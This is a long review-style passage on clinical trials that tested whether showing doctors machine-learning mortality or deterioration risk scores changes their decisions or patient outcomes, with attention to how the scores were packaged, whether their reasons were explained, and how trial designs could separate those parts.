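An explanation of a mortality score can matter only if the score itself might change what a doctor does. Several research groups have tested whether it does by giving clinicians a risk estimate and letting them decide how to respond. Most found little or no change in care, but a few displays that required no response were associated with fewer deaths.

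### One-year risk in heart failure

Doctors find it hard to tell which patients with heart failure are in most danger, so they may not use effective treatments where they would help most. If so, telling doctors a patient's risk should improve treatment. *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of this idea, called REVEAL-HF. The trial enrolled 3,124 adults in hospital with heart failure, identified by a raised blood marker of heart strain and by intravenous treatment. For one group, the electronic record showed clinicians an alert with the patient's estimated risk of dying within a year. The other group received usual care.

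The alert made no detectable difference to patients' outcomes. The Hospitalist reports that it also had no effect on any of a variety of measures of clinical decision-making. Doctors treated both groups alike, so outcomes stayed the same because the score didn't change treatment decisions, not because more intensive treatment failed to help high-risk patients.

Tariq Ahmad, the Yale cardiologist who led REVEAL-HF, told Healio (2022) that "clinicians do not know what to do with this information" unless recommendations come with it. This is plausible, because a doctor who learns that her patient has a 40% risk of dying within a year could reasonably raise the drug doses, refer him for a heart transplant assessment, or ask whether he wants to come back to hospital at all. But REVEAL-HF had no group whose doctors received recommendations, so the trial did not test this explanation.

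The researchers' conclusion, quoted by AJMC, was more cautious: "an information-alone approach" had limited utility, but the alert might have helped a subset of patients too small for the trial to detect. These could be, for example, patients whose doctors had badly underestimated their risk. A benefit to that subset would not justify sending the same alert about every patient.

### A 31-day score in the emergency department

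In a trial in Maastricht, the Netherlands, researchers asked doctors directly whether a score had changed their plans. The score, RISKINDEX, uses a patient's age, sex and routine blood tests to estimate the risk of death within 31 days, on a scale from 0 to 100 (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*). Patients qualified if an internal medicine specialist was treating them and at least four laboratory results were available within two hours.

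Each doctor first fully assessed the patient. A researcher then asked how worried the doctor was, how ill the patient seemed, and whether the doctor would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days. In the intervention group, the researcher then showed the doctor the score and the average risk for emergency patients of the same age and sex. The doctor said whether the score was higher or lower than expected and whether it was a reason to change the plan. Possible changes included another examination, more tests, admission or discharge, intensive care, and new limits on treatment.

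The team published its results in *Nature Communications* in December 2025, according to Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that doctors saw the score for 644 of the 1,303 patients, and that it changed the plan for one of those 644. It also reports that hospital admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, and that 45 patients died in each.

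One change in 644 is a very low rate. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 0.9%, still below the two-percentage-point difference that van Dam and colleagues had sized the trial to detect. The setting may also have encouraged changes, because a researcher asked doctors in person whether they wanted to make one. A score simply displayed in a corner of the screen would probably change even fewer decisions.

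Poor ranking by the model does not explain this. Its AUROC was 0.84, against 0.76 for the doctors' severity rating, 0.74 for their level of concern and 0.73 for the surprise question. Part of the gap comes from the form of the questions. A yes-or-no answer sorts patients into only two groups, which limits its AUROC, whereas a score from 0 to 100 can rank them finely. But the doctors rated concern and severity on ten-point scales, and the model ranked patients better than those ratings too. (It did less well than in three other hospitals, where earlier AUROCs ranged from 0.88 to 0.98.)

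The scores were higher than doctors expected for 26.6% of patients and lower for 24.6%, about 330 patients in total, but only one patient's plan changed. Many of the differences must have been too small to matter, because a score changes a decision only when it moves the patient's estimated risk across the threshold for a different plan. Only 6.9% of the patients died, so a typical difference may have been a risk of 6% where the doctor had expected 3%, which would not justify admission to intensive care.

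The trial took place in one Dutch hospital. Nearly all emergency patients in the Netherlands arrive by referral or ambulance, after someone has already judged that they need emergency care, and 62.5% of the patients in this trial were admitted. A score might have more influence in a department where patients arrive without this screening and doctors send most of them home.

### Risk trajectories on a cardiology ward

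CoMET shows clinicians whether a patient's risk is rising, which might be more useful than a single number. In the PM-IMPACCT trial, which covered 10,422 hospital visits, displaying it did not change the number of hours free of deterioration. The strength of this evidence depends on details of the trial's design.

In their protocol, Keim-Malpass and colleagues divided 85 beds in 56 rooms into 14 clusters and randomly chose which clusters would have the display, choosing again every two months over a planned 20 months. In rooms with the display, the scores appeared on monitors and entered the patient's chart every hour. Research coordinators also attended rounds to point out trends and answer questions, so staff had more encouragement to look at the display than most hospitals would give them. The other rooms had ordinary monitoring. The researchers expected each nurse to see a rise large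 enough to prompt the suggested assessment about once in three shifts.

The arrangement of rooms could have hidden some benefit. Staff on one floor probably looked after patients in both kinds of room, and all clinicians were trained in what a rising score might mean. A nurse who learned from the display to take a slightly faster breathing rate seriously would do so in both kinds of room. Any such learning would improve care in both groups and shrink the difference between them.

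The outcome measure was also insensitive. The researchers counted the hours each patient spent free of events such as death, emergency intubation and emergency transfer to intensive care, up to a maximum of 504 hours (21 days). Patients who went home without an event scored 504, even if they left after two days, and patients who died scored zero. Most patients never deteriorate, so most score 504 with or without a display.

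Suppose that 5% of patients have an event, on average after 100 hours. The mean score is 0.95 × 504 + 0.05 × 100, or about 484 hours. If the display prevented one event in five, a major medical success, the mean would rise by less than 1%, to about 488 hours. A trial of this size would detect that difference about two-thirds of the time, and less often after accounting for the clustering of patients in rooms.

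Good care can also look like harm on this measure. If a nurse notices a growing comet and the patient goes to intensive care at hour 20 instead of hour 30, the patient has ten fewer event-free hours, although the earlier transfer may have saved her life. The PM-IMPACCT result is therefore good evidence against a large reduction in emergencies, but weaker evidence that nurses and doctors ignored the display.

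Results from the children's intensive care unit at the same university look better but come from a weaker design. Spaeder and colleagues compared the 18 months before CoMET was introduced with the 18 months after. Cardiac arrests fell from 3.0 to 2.4 per 1,000 patient days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Arrests in which staff could not restart the heart fell from 1.4 to 0.4 per 1,000 patient days. This drop was statistically significant but was based on only roughly 12 events before and 4 after.

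The team suggests that the warnings helped staff prepare for risky procedures, such as putting in a breathing tube. The study had no simultaneous comparison group, so other changes in the unit could explain the result, and the researchers did not adjust for the children's ages or illnesses. The proportion of children who died after an arrest did not differ between the periods. Any real benefit might have come from the unit's mandatory evaluations rather than the display.

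### Oncologists and a hypothetical algorithm

The hospital trials show little about what doctors thought of the score. A doctor who doesn't change the plan may have dismissed the score, or accepted it and seen no reason to act. A vignette study can distinguish these cases by asking doctors for both a risk estimate and a decision.

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, gave American oncologists three written cases of advanced lung cancer. For each case, the oncologists estimated life expectancy in months and said whether they would begin advance care planning and whether they would refer the patient to palliative care. They then saw the case again with one added sentence from a hypothetical algorithm and answered the same questions. Of the 70 oncologists who started, 51 finished, and 27 of those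 were professional contacts of the lead researcher.

The sentence came in three forms. One gave a range, such as 18 to 24 months, another described the prognosis as good, intermediate or poor compared with the oncologist's other patients, and the third gave both. Each oncologist saw all three forms, one per case, in random order.

The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it fell within 33% of a benchmark from the published Lung Cancer Prognostic Index. Accuracy rose by 20.9 percentage points, from 54.9% to 75.8%. The range alone raised it by 27.4 points, and the range with the comparison raised it by 33.4. The comparison alone raised it by 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

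This result does not establish that algorithms make doctors better at prognosis, because the researchers centered the algorithm's ranges on the same benchmark they used to score the answers. For a patient with a benchmark of 21 months, the algorithm's range was 18 to 24 months, and any answer from about 14 to 28 months counted as correct. An oncologist could copy any figure from the range and be marked accurate without thinking about the patient. Copying is also consistent with the comparison alone not improving accuracy, since it gave oncologists no number to use.

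The benchmark came from an index whose survival figures the team had adjusted after a discussion with five lung cancer specialists, not from the survival of real patients. The algorithm was never wrong by the study's own standard, so the results can't show whether the oncologists would have followed a bad prediction just as readily. The study does show that many of them moved toward the algorithm's prediction, which came without an explanation.

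Their decisions hardly moved. Of 153 pairs of answers, about two changed on advance care planning and one on palliative care. That is a striking gap between belief and action, but the cases left little room for anything else, as the oncologists' first answers show:

| Patient's prognosis | Would begin advance care planning | Would refer to palliative care |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 64.7% | 43.1% |
| Intermediate | 82.4% | 72.5% |
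| Poor | 98.0% | 94.1% |

Nearly all the oncologists had already recommended both services for the patient with a poor prognosis. There was more room for change with the patient who had a good prognosis, but the algorithm confirmed that she probably had years to live. An oncologist who saves palliative care for patients near death would take that as a reason to wait. Guidelines recommend both services for all three patients, so the oncologists who declined were following a policy that a more accurate prognosis could not correct.

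In practice, by contrast, Parikh and colleagues note that about 40% of patients with advanced cancer die without either service. Oncologists filling in a survey have time and know that someone will read their answers. A score might do more in a busy clinic, by reminding a doctor to have a conversation she already thinks is worthwhile but has not got around to. The vignettes could not measure this effect, which depends more on memory and time than on knowledge.

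### Displays that came with fewer deaths

Some studies with a similar approach have had much better results. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested a model that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. The trial randomized 15,965 hospital patients under the care of 39 physicians. Physicians received the model's report for patients in the intervention group, with a warning message if the predicted risk was high.

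*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that 3.6% of the intervention group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the control group, or about one death fewer for every 143 patients. The benefit was mainly among patients whose electrocardiograms the model classed as high-risk. Their hazard ratio was 0.69, meaning that the rate of death at any given time was 31% lower. This pattern would be expected if the warnings caused the benefit, since patients with low-risk recordings get no warning.

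The effect was even larger in a trial of CONCERN, an early warning system for hospital wards. Most warning systems use vital signs, but CONCERN uses nurses' charting patterns, because a worried nurse checks a patient more often, writes more comments and sometimes holds back a drug. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) covered 74 units in four American hospitals, each assigned to have the display or not. The display put a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name in the electronic record. It did not interrupt anyone, and the hospitals kept their existing rules for responding to a deteriorating patient.

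The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital with the display and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjusting for patient differences, the hazard ratio for death was 0.644, and hospital stays were also shorter with the display. CONCERN predicts deterioration in the next 24 hours, including cardiac arrest and transfer to intensive care as well as death, so the trial is indirect evidence about mortality scores. Still, the display came with a large difference in outcomes even though nobody had to respond to it.

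The size of that difference deserves some caution because Rossetti and colleagues stopped following each patient in the mortality analysis at the first serious event. A death after an unplanned transfer to intensive care therefore did not count. Such transfers were 24.9% more frequent with the display. The increase may mean that staff were acting sooner, which may be part of how the display saved lives. But some deaths could also have moved out of the count without any patient being saved.

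The researchers also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the trial's outcomes occurred. If the icon prompted doctors to discuss dying patients' wishes earlier, more of these patients would have been excluded from the units with the display. The benefit may still be real despite both problems, but a count of all deaths among everyone admitted to the units would be more convincing.

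In an earlier trial of over 3,000 babies with very low birth weight, mortality was 20% lower in the group where staff saw a risk score based on subtle changes in heart rate that come before sepsis. Keim-Malpass and colleagues used this trial as part of the justification for their cardiology trial.

### Why a display may change nothing

Clinicians' existing knowledge of the prognosis probably explains a null result for the sickest patients, but not for patients in general. Almost every oncologist, for example, had recommended palliative care for the lung cancer patient before seeing a prediction. However, nearly half the oncologists' first estimates missed the benchmark, and in Maastricht the model outperformed the doctors' intuition and disagreed with it about half the time.

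A better version of this explanation is that a score may change care when it gives clinicians information they didn't already have. RISKINDEX summarizes blood tests that the doctor has just ordered and read. The electrocardiogram model picks up patterns that a physician may not see, and CONCERN shows doctors worries that had stayed in the nurses' notes. Sarah Rossetti, who led the CONCERN trial, credits it with "making nurses' expert instincts visible" to the whole team, in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The heart-rate score for premature babies also fits this explanation. However, CoMET analyzes heartbeat and breathing signals that no nurse could read by eye, and it made no difference on the cardiology ward, so new information may help but isn't enough on its own.

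Whether the score implies a specific action seems to matter more. In REVEAL-HF, the one-year risk did not imply any particular action. The Maastricht doctors had a list of possible actions, but a 31-day risk does not favor a scan over a night's observation. The natural response to a warning that a patient may collapse within a day is to go and check on her. This can explain why short-range warnings such as CONCERN do better than one-year scores. It does less to explain the electrocardiogram trial, where physicians also received a general risk of death and patients still benefited. Trials that combine the score with a prompt or a response team test this explanation more directly.

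Timing is another possible reason. The Maastricht doctors saw the score after making a plan, and the oncologists saw the algorithm's output after committing to an answer. People dislike reversing a decision they have just made, and Parikh and colleagues suspect that their oncologists anchored on their first answers. Asking for a judgment first is also a proposed safeguard against over-reliance, so showing the score earlier may give it more influence but make clinicians' decisions less independent. Late timing cannot explain the PM-IMPACCT result, though, because the display kept updating throughout the stay.

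Some trials may have found no effect because the outcome they measured was too insensitive to show one. This is a serious possibility for PM-IMPACCT, whose outcome had a ceiling of 504 hours. It also applies to mortality in the Maastricht trial, where 45 deaths in each group are compatible with a true difference of more than two percentage points in either direction. But an insensitive outcome cannot explain why the Maastricht doctors, when asked directly, said they would change nothing. In REVEAL-HF, treatment did not change, which makes a hidden benefit for patients unlikely.

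### What these trials can show about explanations

Of these systems, CONCERN came closest to explaining its score. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti and colleagues, 2021), describes a screen that opens when a clinician double-clicks the icon. The screen lists the factors behind the patient's risk level and plots that level over 72 hours, and clicking a factor shows the data from the chart. The team first chose a simple logistic regression model, partly because clinicians in focus groups wanted to understand the score, but the trial report describes a more complex model built from decision trees.

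The trial compared the whole system with no system, so it can't show whether the explanation contributed to the lower death rate. Everyone on a display unit saw the colored icon when they opened the patient list, but they saw the factors only if they asked for them. The icon alone might have worked just as well.

The other displays explained much less. The REVEAL-HF alert gave a risk of death without the reasons for it, and the oncologists read a single sentence. CoMET's separate scores for circulation and breathing give a nurse some idea of where to look, but don't show which measurements are responsible. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Rapid Risk Stratification in the Emergency Department* (2023) uses SHAP to show which patient characteristics and laboratory patterns contributed to individual RISKINDEX predictions, but the Maastricht trial protocol mentions only the score and the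 average for patients of the same age and sex.

Adding an explanation might therefore change care even where a score alone did not. An explanation could help if doctors had ignored the score because they did not believe it. It could also suggest an action, since a doctor who sees that lactate raised the predicted risk has a reason to check for shock. Neither benefit is certain, and an explanation offers little to a doctor who already accepts the score but sees no reason to change the plan.

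Parikh and colleagues attribute part of their null result to the missing explanation and recommend that developers prioritize explainability. Their data do not support this very well. The oncologists accepted the unexplained number often enough to change their estimates of how long patients would live, but they did not change their decisions, so distrust of the algorithm alone does not explain the result.

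## Does tying the score to a prompt or a response team change care?

The doctors in REVEAL-HF and the Maastricht trial learned a patient's risk and had to decide for themselves how to respond. Other hospitals have paired a score with a specific task, such as a text message that asks an oncologist to talk with a particular patient about her wishes. Several of these programs changed care, and some were associated with fewer deaths. The score's contribution is hard to isolate because most of the programs also included reminders, feedback or new routines.

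### Text messages to oncologists

The most detailed evidence is for a package that combines mortality scores with prompts for oncologists to hold serious illness conversations, a structured form of advance care planning that covers what patients understand about their illness and what matters most to them. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested it at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients.

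The score estimates the risk of death within 180 days. Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, built the model from 559 inputs, mostly diagnoses and laboratory results. Its AUROC was 0.87, and about half of the patients it ranked in the riskiest 2% died within six months. The team also gave 15 clinicians printed lists of patients flagged by an earlier version and asked which were suitable for a conversation. The clinicians chose 100 of the 171 patients they assessed. The average predicted risk was 67% for the patients they chose and 64% for the others, so the clinicians based their choice on something other than the size of the risk.

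In the trial, the model scored every patient with an appointment in the coming week. Each Thursday, clinicians got an email with the number of conversations they had held in the past four weeks and a comparison with their colleagues. A link led to a list of up to six of their patients with the highest predicted risk, leaving out anyone below 10%. On the morning of a listed patient's appointment, the clinician got a text message suggesting a conversation, unless the clinician had ticked a box to decline the text or the patient had already had a conversation in the past two months.

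The list identified the patients, showed who had held any earlier conversation and when, and described the patients as people "who may benefit from an SIC" (a serious illness conversation). Manz and colleagues do not mention showing clinicians the percentage or any reasons for it. The oncologist only had to decide whether to have the conversation.

The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic starts with usual care and switches to the intervention on a randomly chosen date. The researchers combined the clinics into eight groups. No group had the intervention for the first four weeks, and then two more groups started every four weeks, so the researchers could compare clinics that had switched with those still waiting. All the clinicians had trained in holding these conversations, and those still waiting kept getting an older weekly email that compared their numbers with their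 colleagues'. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding the lists, the texts and a revised email to training and peer comparison.

Clinicians recorded conversations for 3.6% of appointments with high-risk patients before the switch and 15.2% after it. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 8.2 to 15.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The researchers counted notes written on a special template. Other planning notes stayed at about 2% of high-risk appointments, so clinicians don't seem to have simply switched from those to the template. But some may have started recording conversations they used to have without writing a note.

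Conversations also became more common with patients the model had not flagged, rising from 0.8% of appointments to 2.8%. This relative increase was almost as large as the one for flagged patients (3.6-fold compared with 4.2-fold), though the absolute increase was much smaller. More than half of the conversations in the intervention period were with unflagged patients, for whom clinicians got no texts. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians got used to thinking about mortality. Practice may also have made them more comfortable with the conversation.

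### Forty weeks later

In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks, by which time the study included 20,506 patients. Clinicians documented serious illness conversations at 13.5% of high-risk appointments with the intervention and 3.4% without it, so the effect had not worn off.

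The fourfold difference probably overstates the effect of the intervention. Every clinic had the intervention from week 17, so there were no waiting clinics for comparison in the later months. The odds of a conversation were 4.5 times as high with the intervention in the raw figures, but 2.6 times as high after the researchers adjusted for clinic and calendar period. Part of the rise may therefore have come from changes over time or in the mix of clinics.

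Among patients who died and whose data were available, 10.4% in the control period received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days, compared with 7.5% in the intervention period. Treatment this late rarely helps and can make a patient's last days worse, so a reduction would be a benefit.

This result is fragile. Only 24 of the control patients received late treatment. The unadjusted odds ratio was 0.70 and the adjusted ratio was 0.25, so most of the apparent effect comes from the statistical adjustment. The adjusted ratio is also lower than the separate ratios for flagged patients (0.37) and unflagged patients (0.84), although a combined effect would normally fall between them. Neither separate ratio was statistically significant.

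Deaths in hospital, intensive care in the last month of life and hospice use did not change detectably. The researchers did not measure patients' mood or quality of life. Among patients who died, the share with a recorded conversation rose from 19.5% to 31.4%, but more than two-thirds still had none.

### Which part of the package worked, and for whom

*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) tested part of the package separately. The reminders were already routine at Penn, so all clinicians in the trial received them for patients with at least a 10% risk. The researchers randomly assigned clinical teams to get weekly peer comparisons or not, and separately randomized 4,450 patients to get or not get a short questionnaire before the visit, meant to prepare them for the conversation.

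With reminders alone, 11.2% of patients had a recorded conversation within six months. The figure was 11.5% when either peer comparisons or the questionnaire was added, and 14.1% with both. The extra gain from combining them was barely statistically significant. Peer comparisons alone made little difference, although the results were compatible with a moderate effect in either direction.

This fits the original trial, where clinicians who got peer comparisons without lists or texts rarely recorded a conversation. The lists and texts probably caused most of the increase in recorded conversations. But Takvorian and colleagues used the mortality score to choose patients in all four groups, so their trial can't show whether choosing patients another way would have worked as well.

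The doctors' responses also varied widely. Li, Manz and colleagues (2022), in *Oncologist phenotypes and associations with response to a machine learning-based intervention*, sorted the original trial's 42 oncologists into groups with similar practices. The percentages below are the adjusted chances that a high-risk patient had a recorded conversation.

| Group | Oncologists | Average patients per week | Before | During |
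|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume specialists | 5 | 9 | 3.1% | 20.7% |
| High-volume generalists | 9 | 53 | 1.9% | 10.7% |
| High-volume specialists | 28 | 24 | 2.3% | 7.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that having time may matter, and sensibly recommend that hospitals make time for these conversations. The data only partly support this advice. The generalists saw more than twice as many patients as the high-volume specialists and still responded more. The most responsive group had only five oncologists and 139 patients, so one or two enthusiastic doctors could account for much of its result.

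### A message about transferred patients

*Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* (Mahendraker, Gutierrez-Asis and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at an Indiana hospital that tried something similar with hospitalists, doctors who specialize in inpatient care. The patients had been transferred from other facilities, and the hospitalists usually had not met them before. On a patient's second day, the researchers sent the hospitalist a message with the patient's predicted risk of dying in the hospital within 30 days. They asked whether she agreed, how high she would rate the risk herself, and whether she planned to discuss the patient's goals or call in palliative care.

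The hospitalists planned a discussion or a palliative care consultation for 9 of 42 patients, compared with 4 of 42 similar patients from the month before the pilot. Mahendraker and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but that can't be right for these counts. A standard test gives about 0.13, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The hospitalists agreed that all 42 patients were at risk, but they rated the risk as mild for 17 and planned to act for only 9. Like the oncologists who read written cases, they usually did not make a new plan after accepting a prediction.

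Even a clear increase would have been hard to interpret. The earlier patients' doctors had not received the questions, and asking a doctor whether she plans a conversation is itself a prompt. The COVID-19 pandemic was also bringing more emergency admissions and extra temporary doctors to the hospital. Before the pilot, the researchers had taught the hospitalists which variables the model used. This general explanation of the model doesn't show a doctor why a particular patient has a high score.

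### A warning from an electrocardiogram

The electrocardiogram trial in Taiwan had a stronger design because its researchers randomized individual patients. Each of the 39 physicians could have patients in both groups, so differences between doctors are unlikely to explain the lower death rate. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* covers no other randomized trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

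The model's report appeared in the electronic record, according to the conference abstract *Applying an artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiographic system for reducing mortality*. The warning threshold was the 95th percentile for a broader population, and about 10% of the hospital's emergency and inpatient cases exceeded it. Neither this abstract nor the abstract of the full report, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, mentions reasons for a patient's score.

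High-risk patients in the intervention group received more intensive care than those in the control group, which suggests that the warnings changed what physicians did. Cardiac deaths among high-risk patients were 0.2% in the intervention group and 2.4% in the control group. If each group had about 800 high-risk patients, that is roughly 2 deaths against 19. Across the whole trial, the intervention group had about 56 fewer deaths, so most of the difference must have come from other causes. This is plausible, because a high score also predicted death from sepsis and cancer. The researchers say they do not yet know exactly how the alert reduced mortality. Several of them could profit from the algorithm's commercial license, which is another reason for an independent team to repeat the trial.

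The benefit might not depend on this model. Its scores correlated with age, heart rate and a simple points score based on vital signs. A warning based on those measurements would have flagged some of the same patients, and the extra attention might have helped them too. The trial compared the model's warnings with no warnings, so it can't show whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

An electrocardiogram alert doesn't necessarily lead to action. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) reports a randomized trial of a model that detects a weakly pumping heart, so it is only indirect evidence about mortality scores. The obvious next step after such a finding is an ultrasound of the heart, but patients in the intervention group were about as likely to have one (17.1%) as controls (17.3%). Thirty-day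 mortality was also nearly the same (4.3% and 4.5%).

### Alerts with a planned response on the wards

CHARTwatch, the deterioration warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, combines its alerts with a care pathway for high-risk patients. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) evaluated it in general internal medicine. Unity Health Toronto, the hospital's own network, reported a 26% lower risk of unanticipated death with the system in *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024).

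The study was not randomized. Verma and colleagues compared patients before and after the hospital introduced the system, and also examined medical units without it. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports 13,649 general medicine admissions and 8,470 in the comparison units. The comparison units help to rule out changes that affected the whole hospital, but not changes specific to general medicine. The hospital introduced CHARTwatch in 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting care, and that disruption may not have affected all units equally.

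The choice of outcome is also a problem because the study excluded palliative patients, according to the emergency medicine podcast The SGEM (2024). As in the CONCERN trial, recognizing dying patients earlier and moving them to palliative care could lower the number of deaths counted without saving anyone.

The hospital already had a critical care team that ward staff could call to the bedside. The alerts may have brought the team sooner, or the pathway may have given nurses and doctors clearer instructions for patients they were already worried about. A study of the whole system can't distinguish these possibilities. The published summaries describe alerts and a pathway but don't mention any reasons given for individual scores.

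Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, went further by using staff as intermediaries between the score and the ward. Its program warns of death on the ward or an unplanned transfer to intensive care up to 12 hours ahead, according to *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020). It covers patients who want resuscitation if their heart stops. Moorman credits the program's "alerts and informed intermediaries" with reducing mortality at 19 hospitals. Intermediaries could help by filtering out false alarms or making sure somebody responds, and either benefit would come from the staffing as much as the score. Kaiser also did not randomize its hospitals.

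### A display that saved premature babies

The neonatal heart-rate trial is the best evidence that a score can help without a prompt or a response team. In *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring*, Moorman, Carlo and colleagues (2011) randomized 3,003 very low birth weight infants in nine intensive care units. Computers calculated a score for every infant, but staff could see it for only half of them.

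The score estimates the risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours, so this is indirect evidence about mortality scores. Early in sepsis, a premature baby's heart rate often varies less than normal and briefly slows from time to time. Many of these changes are too small to set off an ordinary monitor's alarm. Staff saw the changing risk but were given no thresholds or required actions, and Moorman mentions no explanation of individual scores.

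*Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* reports mortality of 8.1% with the display and 10.2% without it, or about one fewer death for every 48 infants. Among infants who developed an infection, mortality was 11.8% with the display and 19.6% without it. We would expect to see the benefit in this group if it came from earlier treatment of sepsis. The overall result is somewhat uncertain because it rests on roughly 122 deaths against 153, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

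The display did not significantly increase blood cultures or antibiotic use. Moorman suspects that low scores reassured staff about as often as high scores worried them. If so, the babies received about the same amount of testing and treatment, but at better times.

This trial shows that a displayed score doesn't always need a prompt to change care. Like CONCERN, the display gave staff new information about a danger they knew how to respond to. A six-month cancer prognosis gives clinicians less new information, the right response is less clear, and they can easily postpone a difficult conversation to the next visit.

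### Separating the score from the package

The studies differ in what else changed along with the score, and few explained the score to clinicians. This section includes CONCERN, a warning system based on nurses' charting, for comparison.

| System | Randomized? | Reasons shown for a patient's score | What else came with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn oncology reminders | Yes, by clinic | None described | Patient lists, texts, revised feedback emails |
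| Indiana messages | No | None (general teaching about the model) | Questions to the doctor, pandemic staffing changes |
| Electrocardiogram alert | Yes, by patient | None described | Warning message |
| CHARTwatch | No | None described | Care pathway |
| Neonatal heart-rate display | Yes, by infant | None described | No required response |
| CONCERN | Yes, by hospital unit | Yes, on a second screen | No change in response rules |

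A randomized comparison of a whole package with usual care can show that the package works, but not how much each part contributed, because every patient in the intervention group got all of the parts and no patient in the control group got the part being tested. The Penn result would look the same whether the model's choice of patients was essential or any weekly list of seriously ill patients would have worked. Success without displayed reasons shows that explanations aren't always necessary, but they might still have improved the result.

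Separating the parts takes a trial with more groups. For the oncology reminders, each group could differ from the previous one in a single respect:

| Group | What the oncologist receives | What the comparison with the previous group measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | Usual care | – |
| B | Reminders about patients chosen by a simple rule, such as cancer that has spread | The reminder |
| C | The same number of reminders, about patients chosen by the model | The model's choice of patients |
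| D | As C, with the predicted risk | The number |
| E | As D, with the features behind the prediction | The explanation |

The Penn trial compared C with something close to A. The CONCERN trial compared usual care with a display that included optional explanations, which is closer to comparing A with E. None of the trials in this section compared D with E, the only comparison that would isolate the explanation's effect.

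B and C need the same number of reminders, or the model might appear better just because it produced more. The researchers should count conversations among all patients who later died, including those neither method picked, because counting only listed patients would compare two different groups. They should also record conversations with flagged patients who survived, since an explanation might help by letting a doctor disregard a mistaken reminder, which would lower the total number of conversations.

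Randomizing clinicians or clinics would work better than randomizing patients, because an oncologist who has read explanations for some patients may think differently about the rest. Randomizing beds can mix the groups, as in the cardiology trial of CoMET, where staff moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display.

Such a trial is feasible if it measures decisions. If 15% of patients in D have a conversation and the explanation raises this to 18%, a trial would need about 2,400 patients in each of these two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more to allow for clustering by clinician. Takvorian and colleagues enrolled 4,450 patients in about six months, so a large cancer center could run this trial. Measuring deaths would be far harder, because detecting a drop in 90-day mortality from 3.6% to 3.4% would take about 133,000 patients in each group.

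## Do explanations change whether clinicians accept the advice?

None of the trials described so far compared a score alone with the same score plus an explanation. Several experiments with written cases have made that comparison, though mostly for tasks other than predicting death. In some, clinicians followed explained advice more closely, and in others the explanation made no detectable difference. Interviews suggest that the results are mixed partly because clinicians compare the highlighted features with what they already believe, so the same kind of display can make them more or less willing to accept the advice.

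### Weight of advice

Researchers often measure acceptance by weight of advice, which they calculate as follows:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A hospice nurse might put a patient's risk of dying within two weeks at 40%, see an algorithm's estimate of 90%, and settle on 60%. She has moved 20 of the 50 percentage points toward the algorithm's estimate, so the weight she gave its advice is 20/50, or 0.4. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the algorithm's.

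The weight doesn't depend on how far the first estimate is from the advice. If the nurse puts the next patient at 85%, sees an estimate of 90% and adopts it, the weight is 1, although she has moved only five points. When the first estimate already matches the advice, the formula gives 0/0 and researchers have to drop the case.

Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, used this measure for a mortality estimate. They asked 283 palliative care clinicians, nearly all in Britain, to judge five patients' chances of surviving two weeks, before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. The researchers told half the clinicians that the estimate came from an algorithm and the other half that it came from a clinician in a different profession. The first group gave the estimate an average weight of 0.44, compared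 with 0.31 in the second.

Clinicians saw no explanation for the algorithm's estimate, but the researchers told them that the algorithm had been as accurate as a doctor or nurse in an earlier study. The weight clinicians gave the estimate varied widely (standard deviation 0.36), so some must have nearly ignored it while others nearly adopted it.

General practitioners responded in much the same way to a cancer risk calculator. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) found that GPs gave the algorithm about as much weight as their own judgment (about 0.5 each). Clinicians are evidently willing to shift their estimates substantially toward an algorithm's without knowing how it was produced, at least on written cases.

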